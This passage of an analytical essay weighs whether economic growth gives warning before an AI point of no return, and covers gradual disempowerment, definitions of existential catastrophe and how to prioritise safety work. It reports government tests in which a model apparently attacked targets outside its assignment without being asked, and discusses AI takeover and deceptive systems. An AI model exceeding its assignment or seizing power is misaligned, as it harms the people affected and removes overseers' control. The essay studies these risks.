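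Defenders of the growth measure can also argue that economists know how to measure growth, while nobody knows how to measure a point of no return. Kokotajlo suggests that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better proxy than world output, presumably because investors can respond to a new ability before firms use it.

### Whether the argument reaches transformative AI itself

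Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against using actual growth as a warning sign. Cotra's definition of transformative AI is harder to attack because it is based on how much AI would speed up growth if people used it wherever that was profitable. Kokotajlo calls her version "much better" than waiting for world output to double in a year. Because her definition assumes adoption, delays in adoption are no reason to expect a point of no return before transformative AI in her sense.

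| Mechanism | Can it put the point of no return before actual growth? | Can it put it before transformative AI, in Cotra's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow deployment or regulation** | Yes | Not on its own, because the definition assumes use |
| **Hoarded technology** | Yes | Not on its own, for the same reason |
| **One very expensive system** | Yes | Yes, if using it widely would be unprofitable |
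| **Political or destructive skills come first** | Yes | Yes |
| **Persuasion damages judgement** | Yes | Yes |

In his later review, Kokotajlo also rejects the conditional definition, and the last three rows support him. Karnofsky's original definition handles two of those cases better. It includes any system that is the main driver of a transition, so an AI that took over a government and remade the world would count even if it was expensive. AI tools that slowly made people worse at judging risks might not count under either definition.

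A planner can't tell from growth statistics whether AI meets the conditional definition, though. To track transformative AI in Cotra's sense, planners have to study what AI systems can do, as they would to track a point of no return.

### Why full automation might not show up in output

Even complete automation might not raise measured growth. Statisticians calculate the growth of real output by averaging the growth of each kind of good, weighted by its share of spending. With two goods,

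g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂

Suppose AI automates the production of everything people buy today, and also makes a new good possible. People soon have nearly as much of the old goods as they want, so they spend only 1/67 of their money on them. Production of the old goods then starts doubling every year, while production of the new good stops growing. Measured growth is

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5 percent

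If the economy grew by 2 percent a year before automation, its measured growth has slowed, even though people are much better off and factories can double their output of every old product each year. The old goods' share stays at 1/67 because each time their quantity doubles, people value an extra unit half as much.

However, this economy goes through a boom first. Output of the new good has to grow quickly for some time (30 percent a year for 14 years in one version) before people spend so much on it. An observer would have had plenty of warning. Growth would stay low throughout only if people kept inventing new goods that were slow to produce and spending most of their money on those.

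Economists' models mostly predict that AI will raise growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that automation typically speeds up growth and lowers the share of income that goes to workers. AI that also produces new knowledge speeds up growth further. They think sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

Jones and Tonetti also predict faster growth, but find that the acceleration is "remarkably slow". The reason is "weak links": when tasks depend on each other, output remains limited by whatever people still do slowly. For a rough illustration, suppose machines take over tasks that make up a share s of the economy and do them without limit, while everyone else carries on as before. If one task can only partly substitute for another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), total output can rise to at most

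1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Automating 80 percent of tasks would therefore raise output no more than fivefold.

But a fivefold rise over ten years would mean growing by 17 percent a year. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that in models like Davidson's, the slowest task sets the long-run rate of growth, but partial automation can still cause a temporary burst. Such a burst would be enough for someone who wants a warning.

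Output could even fall. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a simple model in which better automation can lower wages so much that people work less, and total production shrinks while rents rise. The author had previously thought this required a market failure such as a lack of competition. The model shows only that the result is possible.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

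#### Dangerous abilities

OpenAI's February 2026 *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI rated its own models on its own scale, so its ratings are hard to compare with anyone else's.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside the company. Its May 2026 report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points to faster progress on cyber tasks than the trend since 2024. In September the institute reported tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed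 an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show that AI can do serious damage in a simulated network and may do so without being told to. They don't show that it would succeed against well-defended systems whose operators were fighting back, and even a successful attack would be a long way from a point of no return. OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026, so at least one developer could still change course.

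OpenAI has also restricted who can use Astra's most powerful cyber tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). This somewhat resembles Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, although OpenAI's stated motive is safety. An ability can't contribute much to economic growth if its developer keeps it from most customers.

#### Revenue, investment and adoption

AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that it was close to $70 billion by late September 2026. Reuters, also citing a source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's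 annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July.

If these figures are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of world output. That revenue would have to triple every year for almost four years to reach Davidson's $10 trillion. The comparison is rough because customers may get much more value from AI than they pay for, but it shows how an industry can grow very quickly for years without visibly affecting the world economy.

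Spending on data centres is larger. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), added up the four companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results and found a 77 percent increase from $410 billion in 2025. The extra $315 billion is about 0.3 percent of world output. This is good evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but not that AI is already doing much work, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it.

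Adoption by ordinary firms is slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, together show that the share of US firms reporting AI use to the Census Bureau rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. This may happen sooner, since new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. But a firm can report using AI when only a few employees use it for minor tasks.

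The clearest evidence of a delay comes from software, where AI should spread most easily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Something other than writing code must be limiting releases, perhaps testing or deciding what to build. We would expect this from Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and it counts against Christiano's hope of very short product cycles. But this is only one industry, and companies may learn to remove these bottlenecks as they reorganise.

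#### Output and productivity

The newest growth figures seem at first to support Christiano. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, partly because of investment in AI. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026), which covers the government's first estimate, reports that investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software, while housing investment fell.

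A single quarter is a poor guide, since growth was also about 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 but only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of that year. Much of the AI-related growth in 2026 came from building and equipping data centres, so it reflects spending on AI more than work done by AI.

The 4.3 percent growth figure is also uncertain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4 percent, almost a percentage point lower. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised their estimates of software prices. They may change the figure again on 23 December. Economists can measure output more easily than a point of no return, but in an economy full of AI, their measurements depend partly on how they price software.

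Productivity is more informative, because it compares output with the hours people work. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. At the faster rate, output per hour would double in about 32 years instead of 47. But the faster growth started well before companies were using today's AI, and the latest yearly figure is no higher than the average since 2019, though the later revision to output might add a few tenths of a point.

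Workers' share of output also fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Trammell and Korinek's survey suggests the share would fall if AI were replacing labour, but many other things can lower it, including high profits in a boom.

So far, the economy looks more like Kokotajlo's picture than Christiano's. AI has become much more capable, but broad economic statistics have barely moved. Comparing dangerous abilities with economic effects can't show that danger is arriving first, because AI's economic abilities have improved rapidly too, and its dangerous abilities have not yet had effects anywhere near an existential catastrophe. The evidence suggests that L_growth is at least a few years, but we can infer very little from it about L_PONR.

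### What would favour each side

Several developments would make one ordering more likely.

| Observation | Which view gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **The leading AI economies grow by 9 percent or more for several years, and governments can still shut AI systems down** | Growth comes first | Transformation has started and people still have a choice |
| **Software releases and downloads catch up with coding activity** | Growth comes first | Firms are removing the bottlenecks, so the delay is shorter than it looked |
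| **AI can do most desk work, but productivity still grows by about 2 percent a year** | The point of no return comes first | The economic delay is long enough for more dangerous systems to arrive |
| **Developers or governments keep their best systems for themselves** | The point of no return comes first | AI's abilities no longer show up in what people can buy |
| **Officials can no longer act against an AI developer, and growth is still normal** | The point of no return comes first | The disputed order has actually occurred, at least for those officials |

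The observation about desk work could come fairly soon. Kokotajlo once argued that if human-level AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, so growth should have begun to rise well before that. Both agreed that the economy didn't seem to be on such a path. Christiano mostly concluded that AGI was probably more than ten years away, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that growth would not give much warning.

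Growth figures alone can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on when AGI arrives. Progress in AI since then has made Kokotajlo's reading more plausible. World output growth in 2025 was far below 19 percent, and so are the latest American figures. If developers have an automated coder by mid-2028, as Kokotajlo expects, and output is still growing at about its usual rate, there will be little time for a four-year doubling before much more capable systems exist. If AI progress instead slows for a decade while firms catch up, Christiano's order becomes much more likely.

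Christiano's prediction also can't be proven wrong until world output has doubled within a single year, which would be far too late for planners. The eight-year doubling gives an earlier test. Planners don't yet have reason to trust economic warnings, but they will if growth in the leading AI economies climbs towards 9 percent a year while AI systems are still easy to control.

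## Whether preventing existential catastrophe covers what matters about the transition

Economic transformation and the loss of human influence may be a single process, in which case neither would come first. People could lose control of their future because AI takes over the work that companies, governments and cultures used to need them for. The transformation itself would then be the catastrophe, even without a weapon, coup or rogue system.

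Humanity could also survive the transition, keep control of its AI systems, and still end up permanently with a much worse future than it could have had. People who work only on preventing catastrophe might do nothing about this.

### Risks that accumulate

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis. Her main example is a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more of them. She contrasts it with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

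Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack after a few terrible weeks.

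Although historians could date the blackout, forecasting it would help planners little, because the weaknesses that made it fatal had built up over years. Kasirzadeh therefore rejects the usual separation between existential and ethical risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew that separation when he said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Under the accumulative hypothesis, disinformation and surveillance could become existentially serious by leaving people unable to cope with the next shock.

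One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered. Connections between countries also let them share vaccines and food.

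Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms interact. She may be right, but until someone does this work, planners can't use her hypothesis to judge how close society is to the threshold.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that people might mistake for prosperity, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, which ends with a disaster that everyone would notice.

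Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on their view that institutions serve people largely because institutions need people, although people also exert some control deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. For example, shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because employers need their labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

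Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures need people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear.

AI could remove all of these dependencies. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors. Workers would stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, making them easier to replace. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens, and automated police would not refuse orders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, particularly praises the point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and economically productive, but an AI-run culture would not have to.

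Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports their argument, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state depends less on its citizens for revenue. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the police, though, so their example can't show what would happen if a state needed nothing from its citizens.

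This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. Some obvious remedies could make things worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be relying on political influence to protect their economic position, and AI is weakening that influence too.

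The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. If output grew tenfold while the share people control fell from 100 to 20 percent, their disempowerment would be relative, because they would still be twice as rich as before. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might welcome the early years.

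### Why there may be no date to forecast

Someone tracking transformative AI and someone tracking existential catastrophe would be watching the same events here, but they might disagree about when either had happened. Suppose the process has 100 steps, and each causes 1 percent of the loss that extinction would cause. By Greaves's test, no single step is an existential catastrophe, but the process as a whole is.

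*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as something that many agents bring about together, without a single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where any tipping points might be. One might be a soft point of no return, after which people could switch AI off but won't.

Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, returned to the idea in a 2026 post, *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*. He thinks one could argue that the process is already happening through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it unclear when it began.

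He also compares AI to a button that pays $1 million whenever someone presses it. In one version, each press warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree. No single press is to blame, but people who keep pressing will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. In another version, each press has a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, so there is about a 50 percent chance of destruction within 69 presses. This version resembles Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, because one particular press ends the world.

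Planners could still measure how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and AI's share of output, separately from the shares of labour and capital. Tracking AI's share of output would help planners tell whether AI caused the record low in American workers' share in 2026.

### Whether people would let it happen

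People disagree about gradual disempowerment partly because they mean different things by it. Krueger writes that the paper that introduced the concept also contained an argument that it could happen and be catastrophic, and that people, himself included, still tend to confuse the concept with the argument. He lists ten readings and says the paper's main argument is that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about people. Other readings blame capitalism, poor collective decision-making, or a kind of evolution in which whoever gives AI the most power wins. Another is that people will lose their skills by relying on AI too much, though Krueger doesn't fully accept that this would lead to total disempowerment. Evidence that AI users can still think for themselves would count against this last reading but wouldn't affect the argument about companies' and governments' incentives.

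The most developed criticism, in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that people would fight back. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse. He expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them, and others to resist systems they think limit their freedom. Countries would also adopt AI differently, because Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over what companies release. He also suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

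Jedlička is right that a smooth and uniform slide into disempowerment is unlikely, though he accepts that some paths could still end there. But Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that countries which held back could fall behind those that didn't. Resistance would have to succeed while governments still needed the people who were resisting. Violent unrest could give governments a reason to automate their police sooner.

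People might also protect themselves through the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents operate through a new kind of company with human owners, argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that someone must enforce those laws after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces them, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the constraint is built into the AI, it is a form of alignment. The paper's model treats legal penalties as a cost to the AI, so they protect people only while that cost is large compared with what the AI can produce. A billion-dollar fine that might deter an AI making two billion dollars a year would hardly deter one making two trillion.

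A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong doubted that nobody would end up rich, since some shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians would surely own the new wealth and decide how to spend it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. His analogy shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people. If a few shareholders did keep control of AI, most of humanity could still be powerless, and the problem would be the concentration of human power.

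Another commenter, in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thought *corrigibility* would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system accepts correction and helps people keep the ability to correct it. This could work if the system protected everyone's influence, but if it only obeyed its owner, a company could use perfectly corrigible AI to replace its workers and lobby against regulation. Krueger adds that competition may push people to rely on AI even when they don't trust it.

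One reader of Krueger's post found its button example ironic, because if AI systems were pressing buttons that might destroy the world, people would call this a safety problem and try to take away their power. The reader preferred to ask how humans could become safer. So even if people kept control of AI, we would still need to know what they would do with it.

### Challenges beyond AI takeover

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Governments would not speed up by the same amount. A parliament with a five-year term would see 50 years' worth of technological progress before the next election.

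MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as only one of several "grand challenges" that such a period could bring. The others include:

- *Destructive technologies*: new weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people.
- *Concentrated power*: ways for a small group to take control of a country or the world.
- *Value lock-in*: ways to make one set of values permanent.
- *Digital minds*: AI systems whose own welfare or rights might matter.
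- *Space governance*: decisions about who may claim resources beyond the Earth.
- *Competitive pressures*: rivalry that forces people to give up things they value.
- *Epistemic disruption*: changes in how well people can work out what is true.
- *Abundance*: the opportunity to use great new wealth well, which people could waste.

Destructive technologies or a permanent dictatorship could cause an existential catastrophe by almost anyone's definition. Many other failures would not kill anyone or take power away from humanity. For example, people could create billions of digital minds capable of suffering and treat them as equipment while the economy grows and elections continue.

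MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when it would work to concentrate on making superintelligence safe and then let it help with everything else. They identify several reasons it might not. Some challenges would arise before superintelligence, and some opportunities would close early. Early decisions might set precedents, and some preparations take a long time. For example, countries might agree to share the resources of space while nobody can reach most of them, but a country that has already claimed them has much less reason to agree. The argument for starting now is strongest for problems like this one, and much weaker where people could revisit a decision at any time.

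### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways to improve the future. People can make it more likely that humanity survives, or they can make the future better if it does. He calls these *surviving* and *flourishing*. In *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2026), he combines them in a simple model,

V = S × F

where V is the expected value of the future, S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. The best future that people could realistically achieve has a value of 1.

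In his illustration, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, so V is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise V to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise V to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

This result depends heavily on F. Raising survival (S) to 1 gains (1 − S) × F, and raising flourishing (F) to 1 gains S × (1 − F). The two gains are equal when S equals F. Otherwise, raising the lower number gains more. The following figures keep the chance of survival at 80 percent.

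| Value of a surviving future | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Flourishing gain divided by survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 55% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If a single moral mistake could eliminate most of the future's value, a figure as low as ten percent is easier to accept, even for a future in which humanity survives, stays in charge and becomes very rich. For example, if nearly all future minds were digital and led miserable lives, the comfort of everyone else would hardly make up for it. Past societies that kept slaves mostly didn't think they were making a terrible mistake, and people today may be making similar mistakes without knowing it. The possibility of such mistakes is a reason to be unsure about F, but it doesn't give us a way to calculate it.

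### Why survival might still come first

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, held an "existential choices" debate on whether people should put extra effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. The answer depends on whether people can do something about each problem, as well as on its size.

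Suppose a project reduces the risk to survival from 20 to 19 percent. With MacAskill's figures, V rises by 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. A project on flourishing would do as much good by raising F from 10 to 10.125 percent. Even that small change would raise the expected value of the long-term future by more than 1 percent, and it is hard to name a project that would reliably do this. A laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities can at least say which disaster it is trying to prevent.

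MacAskill accepts much of this. His abstract says that work on flourishing is probably less tractable than work on preventing existential catastrophe, meaning that a given amount of effort solves less of the problem. He thinks it makes up for this because the problem is larger and fewer people work on it. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are broadly similar in priority, a much weaker claim than one might infer from the factor of 36.

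Work on gradual disempowerment has the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Duvenaud calls such work "much less shovel-ready" than work on the more familiar danger of AI systems that behave well until they are strong enough to seize power. He thinks the latter is still underfunded.

People can also defend survival on grounds of urgency. Extinction can't be undone, whereas people living in a mediocre future might improve it later. In MacAskill's model, this argument raises F. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that later generations will turn a 10 percent future into the best one. F is then

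0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55

and flourishing is only 3.3 times as large a problem as survival. If work on survival were four times as tractable, it would come out ahead. The argument fails if some group makes its values permanent during the transition, because later generations would not get their chance. How often people could still correct a bad outcome is therefore one of the main questions in the dispute.

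People also agree much more about extinction than about what the best future would be. A campaign for one vision of the future could turn into a struggle that nobody wins. MacAskill can avoid part of this problem because *Better Futures*, the essay series that contains his argument, covers better collective decision-making and AI that helps people deliberate, as well as AI rights and the governance of space. People with different values could support better ways of making decisions, even if they expected to disagree about the results.

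Finally, the model includes only the value of the future as a whole. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so anyone who gives special weight to existing people has a reason to put survival first that doesn't depend on F.

### Which part of the dispute is about words

Suppose humanity survives in comfort but settles permanently into a future worth 10 percent of the best it could have achieved. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition.

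| Definition | Is it an existential catastrophe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent loss of most of the best future still possible** | Yes | The best possible value has fallen by 90 percent |
| **Greaves's loss of expected value** | Not if people should have expected about 10 percent anyway | Settling on this future has caused no loss compared with those expectations |
| **MacAskill's near-total loss of value** | Probably not | A tenth of the value remains |

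If every surviving future in MacAskill's illustration were like this, the probability of existential catastrophe would be 20 percent on his definition and 100 percent on the broadest one, though only the definition would differ. On the broadest definition, work on flourishing is already work on existential risk, so someone who uses it and says that preventing existential catastrophe covers everything important may agree with MacAskill without realising it.

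Relative disempowerment raises the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if people live as well as they do now. Someone who uses "existential catastrophe" only for extinction or collapse would disagree with them about the term but might accept all their predictions.

Changing the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't change the gains of 0.02 and 0.72, or how much a given project would contribute to either. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a mediocre future would be permanent, whether anyone today can improve it, and how much weight to give people who are already alive. Someone who expects later generations to correct most mistakes has good reason to work on survival before flourishing, but someone who expects a small group to lock in the world's values within a few years of building advanced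 AI has much less reason to do so.

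## How the choice of category changes which safety work comes first

Few people who plan safety work can wait for philosophers to settle these disputes. A foundation has to decide now whether to pay for a research centre that will take five years to produce anything, and an AI company has to decide whether to start its next training run. People who agree about the technology can still decide differently, because each category has its own deadline and warning signs.

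### Four decisions

| Decision | Tracking transformative AI | Tracking existential catastrophe | Tracking the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How long a project may take** | Until the transition starts, or longer if the results would help during it | Until someone runs a system that could cause the catastrophe | Until the people who would use the results can no longer act on them |
| **Which research to fund** | Forecasting, and ways to manage growth, jobs and new technologies | Dangerous abilities, alignment and defences against particular weapons | Whatever keeps options open, such as ways to detect and shut down AI systems |
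| **What to monitor** | The share of work that AI could do | What AI systems can do, and try to do, in tests | Whether engineers, regulators and voters can still intervene |
| **When to slow down** | When change outpaces society's ability to adapt | When developers can't show that their safeguards would hold | Before an option closes that a delay would keep open |

The point of no return comes before the catastrophe by definition, so it leaves less time for safety work. Whether it leaves less time than transformation depends on the dispute about growth. Transformation is also a less strict deadline. A plan for retraining workers can still help after AI has begun to replace them, but a method for catching deceptive AI systems does little good once one of those systems controls the computers the method would run on.

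Research priorities differ most for non-technical work. Someone focused on the point of no return might pay lawyers to draft an emergency power to halt training runs, and might fund this before more important work that could wait. Someone focused on transformative AI would consider the emergency power less urgent and tax policy more urgent.

People tracking different categories can also disagree about whether to stop at all. Suppose an AI system is about to automate most office work, passes every safety test and remains easy to switch off. Only the person tracking transformation has much reason to ask for a slower pace. If a small laboratory instead trains a model that is commercially useless but excellent at designing viruses, the person tracking catastrophe has the clearest reason to object.

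Some safety work is a priority under all three categories. This includes testing what AI systems can do while they are still inside the companies, because dangerous or transformative systems may exist there before the public can use them. It also includes protecting the most capable models from theft, preventing them from escaping, and preparing the means to stop a training run before anyone needs them. If two projects would do equal good, the one that finishes sooner should come first under any of the categories.

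### Two projects and two deadlines

The choice gets harder when the slower project would do more good. The numbers in this example are invented. Project A will be ready at the end of 2028 and has a benefit of 6. Project B is more ambitious. It will be ready at the end of 2030 and has a benefit of 8. If a project is worthless after the deadline, then

score = benefit × (1 − probability that the deadline has passed)

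| Deadline | Passed by end of 2028 | Passed by end of 2030 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Point of no return** | 30% | 50% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| **Economic transformation** | 10% | 25% | 5.4 | 6.0 |

Two funders could agree about every probability in the table and still disagree about which project to fund. One who plans around the point of no return should choose A, and one who plans around economic transformation should choose B.

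The ranking depends only on the risk that the deadline passes between the two completion dates. B's benefit is a third larger than A's, so A ranks first if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the deadline will pass in 2029 or 2030, given that it hasn't passed already. That chance is 20/70, or 29 percent, for the point of no return, which puts A first, and 15/90, or 17 percent, for economic transformation, which puts B first. The risk that the deadline passes before the end of 2028 doesn't affect the ranking, because both projects would then finish too late. A funder who becomes more pessimistic about 2027 alone therefore has no reason to switch from B to A.

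The assumption that late work is worthless matters even more, because people may keep some influence after a point of no return. If each project kept a fifth of its benefit after that point, A would score 4.56 and B 4.80, so B would rank higher under both deadlines. B would rank higher if late work kept more than about 9 percent of its value. Before choosing A, the funder should ask who could still use B in 2031. The funder could also ask B's team to publish part of its work by 2028.

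### Degrees and credentials

A long degree resembles project B. If someone begins a five-year doctorate at the end of 2026, most of the career it leads to will come after 2031, which may be too late by Kokotajlo's reasoning. One reader of his post took the argument as a reason not to spend several years on relatively unimportant things for the sake of credentials, and thought most plans for graduate school fit that description.

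The argument is strongest when nearly all the benefit comes at the end. A doctoral student who studies how to detect deceptive AI can publish useful results in the second year, and the deadline hardly affects the value of those results. Someone who studies an unrelated subject because governments prefer to hire people with doctorates gets almost no benefit until graduation.

But people should also consider where their work would make a difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the point of no return will come before she graduates. If it does, a job she could take now would achieve 1 unit of good and the degree would achieve nothing. If it doesn't, the job would achieve 3 and the degree 8. The expected values are

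job: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

degree: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2

The degree is the better choice even though it will probably come too late, and it would remain so unless the chance of an early point of no return rose above 83 percent. This is an argument for work that pays off only if AI develops slowly, because a newcomer may be able to do so little in the fast scenario that she should plan for the slow one.

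Her choice depends mainly on how much she could achieve in the fast scenario. If the job would achieve 6 there instead of 1, perhaps because a laboratory urgently needs people with her skills, its expected value would be 4.8 and she should take it. A large foundation, unlike one student, can fund both kinds of work. If every organisation prepared only for the next two years, none would be ready for AI that took fifteen.

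### How much to spend, and whether to build it at all

Deadlines help planners choose between projects, but not decide how much to spend on all of them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, approach that question with an economic model. Their transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, a much higher bar than Karnofsky's. They then divide the route to disaster into four probabilities: that this AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when they go wrong later (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

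p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

An imaginary planner who acts for everyone compares two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it grows by between 5 and 40 percent, but everyone may die. Well-being at any moment is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes log C, so more consumption always adds well-being and there is no ceiling. When θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1 however rich people get. The results below assume 30 percent growth after a takeover and a planner who discounts the future by 3 percent a year.

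| Question | θ = 1, no ceiling | θ = 2, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting | 45% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| If extinction is certain, how long after takeover it must come for AI to be worth building | 42 years | 379 years |
| Share of consumption worth giving up every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% | Almost all |

Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 2 more realistic, and conclude that the planner would usually prefer to forgo transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. They also conclude that the world spends far too little on reducing the risk. For comparison, they cite about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022.

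The conclusion about forgoing AI depends heavily on how far above subsistence people start. The results imply that they start with about 47,000 times what they need to survive. With θ = 2, they already have 99.998 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so even enormous wealth could add almost nothing. If they started at 50 times subsistence, the planner would accept a risk of about 1 percent, roughly a thousand times higher. That standard is still strict, but it is no longer obvious that nobody could meet it.

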